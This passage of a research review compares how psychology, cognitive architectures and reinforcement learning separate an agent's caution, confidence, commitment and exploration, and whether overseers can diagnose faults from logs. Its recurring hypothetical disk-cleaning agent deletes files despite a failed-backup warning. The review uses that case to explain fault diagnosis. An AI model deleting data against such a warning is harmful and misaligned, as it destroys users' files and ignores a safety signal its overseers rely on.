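| Assumed effect of aiming for accuracy | Simple diffusion | Full diffusion | Linear ballistic accumulator | No fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More caution only | 74% | 73% | 66% | 74% |
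| More caution and greater ease | 78% | 77% | 76% | 84% |
| More caution and longer non-decision time | 83% | 78% | 56% | 66% |

The middle row leaves out three data sets in which ease and caution changed in opposite directions. The ranking of the methods depends heavily on whether we assume that careful people take longer to press. If they do, the simple diffusion model is the best method and the linear ballistic accumulator is the worst by a wide margin. We can't tell from the scores which assumption is right, because nobody has an independent measure of how the instructions affected the students' mental processes.

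A later reanalysis of the same data traced part of the problem to the standard diffusion model, which assumes that evidence arrives at full strength as soon as accumulation begins. With moving dots, however, people seem to need about 400 milliseconds to form a full impression of the direction. Under the standard model, students' average non-decision time was 16 milliseconds longer when they aimed for accuracy than when they aimed for speed. When the model let the evidence strengthen gradually, non-decision time was 3 milliseconds shorter when they aimed for accuracy, a difference that was not statistically significant. This removed the failure of selective influence on non-decision time, but the accumulation rate was still higher when students aimed for accuracy.

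### Separating parameters in learning tasks

Learning tasks come closer to exploration and commitment. People choose repeatedly among options whose payoffs they have to discover, and a model estimates how they learn and how they choose. After each outcome r, the model updates the value Q of the chosen option to

Q + α(r − Q),

where α is the learning rate. A softmax rule with temperature τ then turns the values into choices.

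Researchers usually check such a model with a parameter recovery test. They pick values for the parameters, simulate a person's choices under those values, and fit the model to the simulated choices. If the fitted values are close to the original ones, they can use the task and fitting method to tell the parameters apart. The test relies on the assumption that people behave as the model describes, so a model can pass it and still be wrong about people.

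Some tasks make it impossible to recover certain parameters. In the experiment by Kurtenbach and colleagues, the learning rate α and the temperature τ could not be estimated separately. People learned which of twelve figures to press a button for. Pressing always won money for six figures and always lost money for the other six. Starting from zero, the value of a good figure after n rewards is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ, which is close to nα early on. The choice depends on this value divided by τ, so early choices mostly reveal the ratio α/τ. If nothing else affects the choice, a learner with α = 0.06 and τ = 0.2 presses for a good figure 70% of the time after three rewards. Doubling both numbers changes this to 69%. When Kurtenbach and colleagues fixed the learning rate, they recovered their other parameters almost perfectly, with correlations above 0.99.

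Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, used a task with uncertain rewards. People chose between two symbols. In some pairs both symbols paid off half the time, in others one paid off 75% of the time and the other 25%, and in the rest the better symbol became the worse one halfway through. The model gives the probability of choosing a symbol as

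1/(1 + exp(−βΔQ − φΔC)).

ΔQ is the value of one symbol minus the value of the other, and β is the inverse of the temperature. ΔC is how much more the person has recently chosen the first symbol than the second, and φ is perseverance, the tendency to repeat recent choices whatever their results. Perseverance resembles commitment, but it isn't a threshold that contrary evidence can exceed.

All the parameters in this task, including the learning rate, were recovered well from simulated data. The correlations between true and recovered values ranged from 0.84 to 0.98 when the task showed only the result of the chosen option, and from 0.75 to 0.95 when it showed the results of both options. In real people, the estimates of perseverance and inverse temperature were not significantly correlated with each other.

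The most important difference between the two tasks is probably the uncertain feedback. When a good symbol gives no reward, its value falls, but the person's record of choosing it still grows. Someone with strong perseverance tends to choose it again, while someone who follows values closely is more likely to switch. The size of the shift after a surprise is also evidence about the learning rate. If a symbol gave a reward every time, its value and the habit of choosing it would grow together, and experts could not tell from the data how much each influenced the person's choices.

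Sugawara and Katahira also show that when a model leaves out a parameter that matters, the effect of that parameter can be mistaken for the effect of another. They simulated people who learned equally from good and bad results but had strong perseverance. When they fitted a model without perseverance, these people wrongly appeared to learn more from good results than from bad ones. They also simulated people who learned unequally and had no perseverance. When they fitted a model with a single learning rate, these people wrongly appeared to have perseverance. A model with both perseverance and separate learning rates gave the correct result in both cases.

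The same thing happened with real people. In a new experiment with 143 people in each version, an apparent tendency to learn more from good results disappeared once the model included perseverance. To remove it, the model had to account for several earlier choices, not just the most recent one. But unequal learning remained after the correction in one of two reanalysed older data sets, so it is not always an artefact.

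A disk-cleaning agent that deletes files despite a failed-backup warning may have learned too little from the warning or simply repeated its usual routine. A diagnostic model that includes only one of these causes will attribute the deletion to that cause.

Simple performance measures can mislead too. When Kurtenbach and colleagues withheld feedback in some blocks, people seemed better at telling good figures from bad ones, because wrong presses fell by 15 percentage points and correct presses by only 8. In fact, people had become more reluctant to press, and since they had begun with a strong tendency to press, this prevented more wrong presses than correct ones. A model in which only this general tendency changed fitted better than one in which the temperature changed. A lower temperature would have meant that people were making better use of what they had learned, which is how the drop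 in wrong presses would naturally be read.

### Does a parameter keep its meaning in another task?

Recovery tests show whether researchers can estimate a parameter within one task. To predict what a person will do elsewhere, they also need the estimate to hold on another day and in another task. Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, tested all three requirements on 548 people, who completed five tasks online. The tasks involved:

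- choosing among four doors whose chances of reward and punishment kept changing
- deciding whether a reward was worth the mental effort
- exploring slot machines with certain or uncertain payoffs
- choosing between a sure amount and a gamble
- judging the direction of moving dots when one answer paid off more often

Two weeks later, 115 of the participants did the tasks again. For each task, Pike and colleagues fitted five models and kept the best.

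Recovery was excellent for most parameters, with correlations above 0.75. The clearest exception was sensitivity to reward in the moving-dots task, at about 0.46. Reliability over the two weeks averaged 0.43 when the researchers fitted each session separately. It rose to 0.64 when they fitted both sessions in one model, which accounts for the uncertainty in each estimate. Three of the four parameters in the moving-dots task had a reliability of zero with either method.

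Parameters that were supposed to measure the same thing in different tasks were mostly unrelated. The strongest correlation between two tasks was about 0.23, for inverse temperature. A joint model raised it to 0.35, so a person's inverse temperature in one task accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. When Pike and colleagues looked for patterns across all the parameters, grouping them by task fitted better than grouping them by what they were meant to measure, although neither fitted well.

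Measurement error explains some of this, but probably not all, because the link stayed modest in the joint model. The evidence on learning rates is weaker, because only two of the five tasks had a learning rate in their best model, and one of those was the unreliable moving-dots task. The weight people put on uncertain options, the closest match to an AI agent's exploration parameter, appeared in only one task, so the study can't show whether it generalises.

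None of these models included boundary separation. *Retest reliability of the parameters of the Ratcliff diffusion model* (Lerche and Voss, 2016) reports retest correlations above 0.70 for both boundary separation and accumulation rate in three tasks: recognising words, remembering items, and responding to associated words. Caution, as measured by boundary separation, is therefore fairly stable when the same person repeats the same task. The same person could still be careful in one kind of task and careless in another.

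A parameter can be identifiable in one setting without being a stable trait. An engineer might estimate an agent's caution precisely from a thousand file deletions and still have little idea how cautious it will be when it sends emails.

### What carries over to artificial agents

Dutilh and colleagues' greatest difficulty was that they could not observe what their instructions had done to the students, so they needed three ways of scoring. Logging removes this difficulty when an agent follows an explicit rule. The designer can change the threshold T, confirm from the log that the confidence estimate p stayed the same for the same evidence, and know the correct answer before asking anyone to diagnose the change.

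Designers can also run a more demanding recovery test. They set the real agent's parameters, let it act, and check whether an analyst can recover those settings from its behaviour. Because the choices come from the agent and not from a simulation of the analyst's model, a wrong model is more likely to make the recovery fail. Designers can also restart the agent from exactly the same state thousands of times, whereas people get tired and remember earlier trials.

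Response times are harder to apply to AI agents. The diffusion model uses them to separate caution from skill, but the time a language-model agent takes also depends on how busy the server is and how much text the model writes. The number of checks the agent makes before acting may be a better counterpart, but an agent could check more either because it is cautious or because it values exploration.

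The same logged parameter value can also produce different behaviour in different tasks. Suppose an agent's threshold for acting is T = 0.9 in every task. It is well calibrated about backups but overestimates by 0.15 the chance that it has the right email recipient. It therefore deletes folders only when the chance of a backup is above 90%, but sends emails when the chance of having the right recipient is just over 75%. Someone watching only its behaviour would conclude that it is less cautious with email, even though its logged threshold is identical in both tasks.

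A network trained end to end may have no threshold to log. An auditor then has to estimate one from the network's choices, as psychologists do with people, and the estimate will depend on which parameters the auditor's model includes.

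## How do cognitive architectures keep these parameters apart?

A cognitive architecture is a design for a whole mind that researchers use to build working programs, covering perception, memory, motivation and action. Some architectures have control parameters that their designers chose and named. A researcher can read these parameters while the program runs, instead of estimating them from choices as psychologists do with people.

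### Four settings in Psi theory

The psychologist Dietrich Dörner developed Psi theory to explain how people act in complex, changing situations. *PSI* (2013) describes an agent with five basic needs. An unmet need creates an urge, and an urge and a goal that would satisfy it together form a motive. Several motives can be active at once, but only one controls what the agent does.

The AI researcher Joscha Bach built a software version called MicroPsi. *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture* (Bach, 2016) lists four modulators, settings that affect how the agent perceives, remembers and chooses, whatever its current goal is. Each resembles one of the four quantities in this report, but none matches exactly.

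| Modulator | Effect of a higher setting | Nearest quantity | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | The agent is readier to act | Caution, reversed | An aroused agent may be as ready to flee as to take a risk |
| Resolution level | Perception, recall and planning become more detailed | Confidence, indirectly | It improves the evidence, not the agent's estimate of whether it is right |
| Selection threshold | A rival motive must be stronger to take over | Commitment | It compares one goal with another, not evidence with a plan |
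| Securing rate | The agent checks its surroundings more often | Exploration or caution | Checks bring information and also delay risky acts |

Psi theory has two further estimates, certainty and competence, that come closer to confidence. Certainty is how well the agent can predict its surroundings, and competence is how well it expects to cope with them. Both are mostly general impressions, whereas confidence as defined in this report applies to a single belief, such as the belief that a backup exists.

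The selection threshold is the easiest modulator to put into numbers. In a simple version, a motive's strength is its urge multiplied by the expected chance of satisfying it. Suppose an agent is fetching fuel with an urge of 0.6 and a 50% chance of success, which gives a strength of 0.30. Its urge for water is 0.7 with a 60% chance of success, which gives 0.42. The water motive is stronger by 0.12, so the agent turns back for water if the threshold is 0.1 but carries on if it is 0.2. If it then sees that the fuel store is probably empty and lowers the chance of success to 10%, the fuel motive drops to 0.06 and the agent switches at either threshold. In this scheme, contrary evidence affects the choice only through the expected chance of success.

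A low resolution level can look like overconfidence. Dörner and Starker's *Should successful agents have Emotions?* describes its effects as rough planning, superficial perception and shallow recall. A disk-cleaning agent in that state might glance at a folder called "backup-old" and conclude that a backup exists. Correcting the agent's stated probabilities would not fix the underlying problem, which is that it didn't look closely enough.

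### Emotions as regions in a space of settings

Bach describes an emotional state in Psi theory as a configuration of the whole system, which has no separate emotion module. He plots the state on six axes: the four modulators, pleasure or distress, and how strongly the agent is directed towards a goal. Each emotion occupies a region of that space. Anger, for instance, follows a sudden loss of competence. According to Dörner and Starker, arousal then rises and resolution falls, so the agent recalls few options, plans roughly, acts quickly and takes risks.

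An overseer could use a label such as "angry" as a warning that an agent is likely to act hastily, but the label is less useful for choosing a repair. One agent may be in the anger region because it underestimates its competence after a single failed command. Another may estimate its competence correctly but have an arousal setting that reacts too strongly. Checking the calibration of each agent's competence estimate would distinguish the two cases.

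The modulators also tend to move together, because certainty and competence each drive several of them. If nothing else drove them, four modulators would depend on two numbers, and a researcher could estimate at most two combinations of their effects from logs of ordinary runs. The urgency of the agent's needs adds some independent variation, but the modulators are still likely to be collinear in normal use. To learn what one modulator does, a researcher has to hold it fixed while the others vary.

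Dörner and Starker came close to doing this. Their Psi agents controlled a robot that collected nuggets on a simulated island, where it needed water and fuel and had to avoid damage. Twenty agents with different "personalities", or rules for how strongly events change the modulators, played the game normally and then with arousal and resolution fixed at a medium level. Their behaviour differed significantly between the two conditions on six of eight measures. When arousal and resolution could vary, the agents found far more nuggets and broke down less often, but visited fewer places.

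This experiment shows that adjusting the two settings helped on the island, but not which setting helped, because Dörner and Starker fixed both at once. They also tested only a medium fixed level, which may have been a poor choice. They reported a correlation of 0.88 between the behaviour profiles of 20 Psi agents and 20 people, but such a match doesn't establish that each parameter is identifiable. The experiment also didn't require anyone to work out which setting had caused an agent's failure.

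Dörner, the theory's founder, and his colleagues Schaub and Detje warn in *Das Leben von Ψ* that psychologists cannot safely split mental processes into components, because anyone who thinks for long also gets annoyed at failing or proud of an idea. On this view, the coupling between settings is part of what makes the agent lifelike, and removing it would defeat the purpose. There is also little quantitative evidence for the theory. Frank Ritter, the series editor of Bach's book *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence*, describes its models as theoretical explorations, not validated models of cognition.

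In a related design, the software assistant in *Creating and Capturing Artificial Emotions in Autonomous Robots and Software Agents* records its artificial emotions in a knowledge graph and uses them when it plans. An auditor could also use this record. The assistant outperformed a version without emotions in planning and decision-making, but the comparison did not test whether the record would help a person find a fault.

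### Intentions with conditions for dropping them

In belief-desire-intention agents, commitment is a separate component. The agent updates its beliefs, works out its options and adopts some of them as intentions. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* describes an intention as restricting later deliberation until a stated condition ends it, such as success, impossibility or the loss of its original purpose. This stops the agent from drifting away from its goal or replanning endlessly.

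Suppose the disk-cleaning agent works like this and carries on after a failed-backup warning. If it has a rule to reconsider when a backup fails, an engineer can check whether the warning changed its belief about the backup. If the belief didn't change, the agent misjudged the evidence. If the belief changed but the agent still carried on, the program didn't follow the rule. If the rule didn't cover backups, the fault would be in the commitment strategy.

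In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested how committed an agent should be to its plans. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear. Agents scored points by reaching a hole before it vanished, and planning took time. Bold agents finished a whole plan before reconsidering it, while cautious agents reconsidered after every step. "Cautious" here refers to low commitment, not to how much evidence an agent demands before a risky act.

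Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and measured each agent's score as a share of the points available. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time rethinking plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when it changed quickly, because they noticed sooner that a plan had become hopeless.

A small calculation shows how this reversal arises. Suppose a hole is ten steps away and vanishes with probability q during each step. Each step and each round of planning takes one unit of time. The bold agent plans once and takes all ten steps, so every attempt lasts 11 units. The cautious agent replans at every step, so each step takes two units, but it gives up as soon as the hole is gone. Its average attempt lasts 2(1 − (1 − q)¹⁰)/q units. Both agents succeed with probability (1 − q)¹⁰ per attempt.

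| Chance that the hole vanishes, per step | Bold: successes per 100 units of time | Cautious: successes per 100 units of time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| 20% | 0.98 | 1.2 |

The cautious agent overtakes the bold one when q passes about 14%. When the bold agent's success rate drops from 8.2 to 0.98, most of the drop comes from the faster world, since making the agent cautious would raise the rate only to 1.2. An engineer who saw only the drop might blame too much commitment. To judge whether a commitment setting is faulty, the engineer must also measure how quickly the agent's surroundings change. *Introducing the Tileworld* had already proposed the general hypothesis that the best strategy for managing deliberation depends largely on the environment. Tileworld's developers later replicated and extended Kinny and Georgeff's experiments, and again found that the environment made a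 significant difference.

Boldness in these agents sets how many steps they take before reconsidering, so unlike the threshold κ, it does not depend on evidence. An agent that reconsiders every ten steps does so whether or not anything has gone wrong. Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that reconsider when particular events occur, such as the disappearance of the target hole, which is closer to how κ works.

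Theorists hold that such an agent should ideally deliberate exactly when doing so would change its intentions. This suggests a direct way to measure commitment. A designer could restart a simulated agent from each point in a run, force it to reconsider, and see whether it changes its plan. Too many missed changes would indicate too much commitment, and too many reconsiderations that changed nothing would indicate too little. Kinny and Georgeff measured how well agents performed, but did not ask whether an observer could infer an agent's boldness from its behaviour.

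### One signal for each learning parameter

In 2002 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that four brain chemicals, called neuromodulators, correspond to four elements of reinforcement learning. In his scheme, dopamine carries the error in predicted reward, serotonin sets how much later rewards count, noradrenaline sets how random choices are, and acetylcholine sets the learning rate. Only noradrenaline's role corresponds to one of the four quantities in this report, and it covers only random exploration.

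Later work suggests that Doya's one-to-one mapping of chemicals to parameters is too simple. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (Tiwari, 2025) draws on a theory that a high background level of noradrenaline makes behaviour more variable and the brain more ready to learn. If the theory is right, noradrenaline changes two of Doya's parameters together, temperature and learning rate. A researcher who gives people a drug that raises noradrenaline would then need a task that can separate the two effects.

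Tiwari's own design also assigns one signal to each learning parameter. It adds three signals to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy in small steps. All three depend on how well the agent predicts. Let V(s) be the future reward that the agent expects from situation s. After it receives a reward r and reaches the next situation s′, its reward prediction error is

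δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where γ is the discount on later rewards. At every step the agent updates its signals as follows:

stress ← 0.95 · stress + 0.05 · max(0, −δ)

curiosity ← 0.99 · curiosity + 0.01 · (error in predicting s′)²

confidence = 1/(1 + variance of V over the last 50 steps)

Stress builds up after unexpectedly bad results and raises the learning rate to as much as six times its base value. Curiosity controls how strongly training rewards varied actions. Confidence limits how far a single update can change the policy.

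The name "confidence" is misleading because the signal measures whether V is steady, not whether V is right. An agent that always expects a reward of 10 and always receives nothing would have full confidence as long as V did not change. The signal also depends on the units of reward. If V has a standard deviation of 1, confidence is 0.5. Multiplying every reward by ten would reduce it to about 0.01 without changing the task.

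Signals computed from related errors can still carry separate information. The formulas imply roughly the following responses, each a fault signature of the kind described earlier.

| Event | Stress | Curiosity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The physics of the task changes and performance collapses | Up | Up | Down |
| Two familiar objects swap their rewards | Up | Same | Down |
| The agent enters a new area without rewards | Same | Up | Same |
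| Familiar actions suddenly pay more | Same | Same | Down |

The four patterns differ, so the signals are not copies of one another. But the first event moves all three, so events of that kind alone can't show what each signal contributes. Tiwari's main test used an event of this kind. The agent learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, and after 500 episodes gravity tripled and the pole's mass doubled. The EILS agent recovered within about 50 episodes. Ordinary PPO never recovered, partly because its learning rate had by then decayed almost to zero.

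Tiwari then switched off the effect of stress on the learning rate. The agent still explored, but it no longer coped with the change in gravity. This is good evidence that stress does something curiosity can't replace, though there was no matching test for curiosity or confidence. Tiwari also describes a task in which two keys swap their rewards. Results from that task would have helped to separate stress from curiosity, but Tiwari gives results only for the pole and a maze.

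The readings from the pole experiment would be hard to use for diagnosis. Stress rose to 3.5 while the agent was failing and settled at about 4.0 after it had recovered, so an overseer watching the stress signal would see a slightly worse reading from the recovered agent than from the failing one. The learning rate hardly changes once stress is above 2, because the formula that links them levels off.

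The account of curiosity has a more basic problem. The reward for varied actions is

0.1 · σ(c − curiosity),

where c is a target level and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the deletion formula. With c = 1, a bored agent whose curiosity is 0 gets a value of 0.073, and an agent whose curiosity is 3 gets 0.012. The formula makes the agent more random in familiar surroundings. Yet Tiwari explains the maze results by saying that this value goes down once the agent has learned an area. Both can't be right, and an engineer who relied on the explanation would turn the setting the wrong way.

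### Internal signals that have to reach the choice

Sanyal (2026), in *ReCoN-Ipsundrum*, shows that an internal signal can be active without affecting behaviour. The agent runs on a request confirmation network, a method for carrying out scripts of perception and action that Bach helped to develop. Sanyal compared three versions. The basic version reacts to what it senses and plans a few steps ahead. The second adds a feedback loop that keeps a sensation going after its cause has disappeared. The third adds what Sanyal calls affect, a simulated bodily budget with readings for pleasantness and arousal, and these readings enter the score of each possible action:

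score = 2.0 · pleasantness − 1.2 · arousal − 0.8 · sensation − 0.4 · (distance of the budget from its target) + other terms.

In one test, each agent touched a hazard once. Sanyal then removed the hazard, put the agent in a safe place and recorded the actions it planned over the next 200 steps. Sanyal treated frequent plans to turn instead of move forward as caution.

| Version | Sensation remaining after contact | Steps of planned caution |
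|---|---|---|
| Basic | About 0 | 5 |
| With feedback loop | 0.24 | 5 |
| With feedback loop and affect | 0.15 | 90 |

Sensation lasted longest in the second version, but that version was no more cautious than the basic one, so its sensation reading was not a reliable measure of caution. Caution lasted only when the internal state was also used to score actions. The estimate of 90 steps is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 52 to 128, but the whole interval is far above 5.

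The result is less surprising because the third version's score penalizes forward moves when arousal is high, so Sanyal had partly programmed the caution in. Adding affect also introduced several variables at once and let the agent register pleasant sensations, which the other versions ignore, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these additions produced the caution.

Affect also changed exploration. When the agents were free to wander without rewards, the third version stopped to look around 31.4 times on average, compared with about 0.9 times for the others. Sanyal counted these scans by turns on the spot, and turning was also the measure of caution in the hazard test. The parameters are visible in the code, but these two measurements don't separate them, because an observer can't tell from a turn whether the agent was being careful or curious.

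Even when a signal does affect an agent's choice of action, it can push that choice in either direction. *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) reviews agents that monitor their own condition, such as their energy, mechanical strain or uncertainty. In one formula, the agent picks actions by the softmax rule, with a temperature that depends on this condition. A designer can make the temperature fall as the condition worsens, so that the agent sticks to safe, familiar actions, or rise, so that it searches for a way out. Both rules have precedents in biology. An overseer who sees a "low energy" reading can therefore predict little about what the agent will do without also knowing which rule it follows.

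Candia-Rivera also argues for treating such variables as parts of one shared internal state that jointly regulates stability, anticipation and exploration. This design may suit an agent that has to keep itself running, but it couples the variables, which makes causes hard to tell apart. The framework's proposed criteria concern self-regulation, not how easy it is to find a fault.

### What language-model agents have taken over

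*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* compares ten older architectures with 42 recent systems. The ten include the belief-desire-intention tradition but not Psi theory. The review grades each borrowed mechanism from 0, for a similar idea, to 4, for a control rule that improves with experience. Explicit intentions reached grade 3 in some language-model agents, as did rules that make an agent ask for help, use a tool or stop when it is uncertain. Grade 3 means that a defined trigger changes what the agent does. A single coder assigned the grades, and the review calls them provisional.

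Language-model agents still lack much of what older designs specified. An agent may store its plan as ordinary text, whose meaning then depends on how the model later interprets it. Calling a field "intention" doesn't give its contents any control over the agent, much as the sensation in Sanyal's second version had no control over that version's caution. A useful record would also include the reason the commitment still holds and the event that would end it. The review found no portable design that covers continuing, reconsidering, delegating, suspending and abandoning an intention.

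Similarly, an agent may estimate its uncertainty when deciding whether to use a tool, but it usually doesn't use that estimate elsewhere. The review found no system that carries one calibrated estimate through memory, planning, tool use and the decision to stop. If the disk-cleaning agent is 80% sure that a backup exists while it plans, that estimate may no longer be available when it issues the delete command. An engineer could then find the estimate in the log and still not know whether it affected the deletion.

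The review also distinguishes two failures that both involve commitment in the everyday sense: drifting away from a goal, and settling too early on an approach that is consistent but wrong. More commitment would help with the first but could make the second worse. The review proposes keeping the intention outside the model and separating the authority to change the method from the authority to change the goal. The disk-cleaning agent could then switch from deleting the folder to compressing it, while its goal of freeing space stayed fixed. The review presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing, and predicts that it will fail if agents cling to stale intentions, switch back and forth or stop too soon.

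## How does reinforcement learning keep them apart?

Reinforcement learning researchers have separated several control parameters in learning agents. Most did so to improve the agents' performance, and only a few tested whether the separation also helps people diagnose failures.

### A second network for novelty

Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, describe the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a collection of Atari video games. In some of these games, a player may need hundreds of actions to get the first reward. To keep exploring, the agent gives itself an extra reward for reaching new situations. It scores each action a in situation s as

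Q(s, a) = Qe(s, a) + β · Qi(s, a),

where Qe is the game score it expects from then on, Qi is the novelty it expects, and β is the weight on novelty. Two networks with the same architecture learn Qe and Qi from the same experience.

The agent learns 32 policies, each with its own β and its own discount γ on later rewards. Before each game, a bandit algorithm picks one of the 32, favouring those that have done well recently. It compares them by game score alone, so a policy that finds a lot of novelty but scores badly is picked less often.

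In the earlier disk-cleaning example, deleting was worth 5 and checking first was worth 4, plus a bonus of 2 for what the agent would learn. If Qi supplies that bonus, the agent checks when β = 1 but deletes when β = 0.3, because checking then scores only 4.6. Checking would also score 4.6 if β were 1 but the novelty network had wrongly learned Qi = 0.6. Someone who sees only the agent's choices can infer only the product β · Qi, but an engineer who can read both numbers knows whether to raise β or retrain the network.

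However, novelty is an imperfect proxy for useful information. A backup server that the agent has checked a thousand times is no longer novel, even if its current status is the only fact the agent needs.

Agent57 beat the human benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion to beat it on the last game, *Skiing*. The best earlier agent in the comparison had beaten the benchmark on 52 games. On ten difficult games, removing the separate networks lowered performance by more than 20%. In theory, one network and two networks optimise the same objective, so the gain comes from easier learning.

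A small test shows why using separate networks makes learning easier. An agent in an empty room earns a reward of 1 for reaching a coin, which also ends the episode. The agent scores best by walking straight to the coin but sees the most new squares by avoiding it. When one network learned both values, the score-seeking policy did worse as the weight on novelty grew. The weight had far less effect when each value had its own network.

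Agent57 is now mainly of historical interest. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a later agent, MEME, that scored about 84,000 on the game *Alien* after a billion frames, compared with about 3,000 for Agent57 after the same number of frames.

The Agent57 experiments are good evidence that separate networks improve learning, but they did not test diagnosis. The design also ties β to γ, so the more exploratory policies tend to have shorter time horizons. In the game *Hero*, the bandit usually chose a high β with a low γ, and we can't tell from that choice which of the two helped.

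Exploration can be split further. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, gave simulated agents different internal rewards in a world with slippery ice and deadly lava. An agent rewarded for information gain, meaning improvements in its predictions, discovered the most but often died, because it kept trying to predict the ice and slid into the lava. An agent rewarded only for empowerment, meaning control over what happens next, never died but stayed where it started. Adding the two rewards together gave a better ratio of discoveries to deaths. Someone who counted only the deaths might have blamed too little caution, although the agents differed only in their internal rewards.

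### Splitting the reward into components

A reward is often a sum of several parts. In Q-decomposition, which Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars proposed in 2003, the agent learns a separate value for each part and picks the action with the highest total:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₘ(s, a).

Each value has to be estimated on the assumption that the whole agent will choose the later actions. If the value for lost files were estimated as though avoiding losses would be the only aim from then on, the estimate would be based on the agent checking every later folder and would understate the danger.

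Suppose the disk-cleaning agent has three components.

| Component | Delete now | Check first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space freed | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Files lost | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Time spent | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Total | 6 | 5.5 | +0.5 |

The agent deletes because checking takes time. Freed space has the largest values, but they are the same for both actions, so they don't affect the choice. If the designer set the penalty for a lost folder at 100, the value of −2 for lost files implies that the agent expects to lose files 2% of the time. An engineer can compare this with the actual rate, and if that is 20%, the agent is overconfident. If 2% is right, the engineer should look at the penalties for lost files and lost time.

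In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) used this method to find faults in simulated control tasks. They also measured each component's influence, roughly how much the agent's action would change if that component were removed.

In one task, a two-legged robot had to walk over obstacles, with a reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling. Early in training it often stood still. The influence readings indicated that the penalty for falling dominated the reward for moving, a problem that can look like too little exploration. MacGlashan and colleagues started the weight on the penalty at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training. The robot made more forward progress early on and learned faster.

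In another task, an agent landing a spacecraft predicted most components of its reward accurately, but its prediction of the landing reward was wrong near the end of an episode. The simulator gave this reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations did not change during the wait, so it could not tell how close the reward was. Adding a timer to its observations improved the prediction. A single prediction of total reward would probably have hidden this problem with the agent's observations.

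These examples are the most direct evidence here that a split helps with diagnosis. However, they are demonstrations by the tool's inventors, MacGlashan and colleagues, who did not compare them with the work of engineers without the tool. The simplest version of the split agent also performed significantly worse than the undivided agent, and matched it only after two changes to the training method.

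Reward components are parts of the goal, not control parameters. They can help an engineer confirm or rule out a wrong goal, which is very hard to do from behaviour alone, but they can't directly show how much an agent explores or how strongly it commits.

### Did reward components help people find faults?

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed an agent playing a simple strategy game to 124 people with no AI training. Some saw bars with the agent's value for each reward component, some saw maps of what it was paying attention to, some saw both, and some saw neither. People who saw the bars gave significantly better descriptions of how the agent worked than those who did not.

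The agent was faulty because it expected heavy penalties for damaging friendly units, even when it was attacking an enemy. During training it had sometimes attacked friendly units at random to explore, and its value estimates included the penalties for those attacks. The random attacks stopped after training but the estimates did not change, so an exploration setting from training made the agent look overly cautious.

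Only eight people pointed out this fault, and all eight had seen the bars. The bars seem to have made the fault visible, but most people who saw them still missed it. The bars also did not reliably help people predict the agent's next move. For three of the fourteen decisions, people who saw both bars and maps made the worst predictions and people who saw neither made the best.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) describes two studies in which people had to work out agents' priorities but not find faults. One driving agent, for example, earned 8 points for being in the right-hand lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up. Reward bars helped people identify these priorities. The bars had an advantage in the second study, which used *Pac-Man*, because the researchers had worked out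 the correct priorities partly from the same values that the bars displayed.

### Commitment as the cost of choosing again

An option, in reinforcement learning, is a plan that lasts for several steps. It has a rule for where it can start, a policy to follow while it lasts, and a probability of stopping in each situation. An agent can learn all three. In a common design, training makes stopping more likely in situation s when

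V(s) − Q(s, o) > η,

where Q(s, o) is the value of continuing with option o, V(s) is the value of choosing again, and η is the deliberation cost. If η is zero, the agent learns to stop as soon as something else looks slightly better, and options tend to shrink to a single step. Designers added the cost to keep options long enough to be useful.

Suppose the disk-cleaning agent has started a deletion plan when it learns that the last backup failed. The value of continuing drops to 4, and choosing again is worth 4.5. An agent trained with η = 0.2 will tend to stop, while one trained with η = 1 will tend to continue.

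If the agent carries on after the warning, an engineer can check for three faults. If the value of continuing did not drop, the agent misjudged the evidence. If it dropped but the gap stayed below η, the agent was too committed. If the gap was above η, the agent had not learned the stopping rule properly. This last fault is most likely in situations that were rare in training, because the designer sets only η and a network has to learn when to stop.

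The deliberation cost differs slightly from the threshold κ because it is measured in units of reward rather than evidence. Its effect therefore depends on how large the rewards are. If every value in the example were ten times larger, the gap would be 5, and even the agent with η = 1 would tend to stop. Unlike the bold agents in Tileworld, an agent with a deliberation cost can respond to events as they happen.

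### Caution as a price, or as attention to the worst cases

One way to make an agent cautious is to limit the harm it may cause. The designer asks for as much reward as possible while keeping the average harm C below a limit L. A standard method turns this into a single objective,

reward − λ(C − L),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a price on harm. During training the price rises when harm is above the limit and falls, though never below zero, when harm is under it.

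Suppose freeing a folder's space is worth 1, losing its files counts as 1 unit of harm, and λ is the weight on each unit of harm. If the agent puts the chance of a backup at p, deletion is worthwhile when 1 − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > 1 − 1/λ. A weight of 10 is therefore equivalent to a caution threshold of 0.9.

The penalty for lost files can also hide overconfident estimates, because raising it raises the threshold and cancels the error. Suppose the agent needs a true threshold of 0.9 to stay within the limit, but it overestimates every p by 0.05. It will lose too many files, so the penalty will rise from 10 to 20, which raises the threshold on its own estimates to 0.95. Without a calibration check, an engineer can't tell whether a high penalty comes from a strict limit or from bad estimates.

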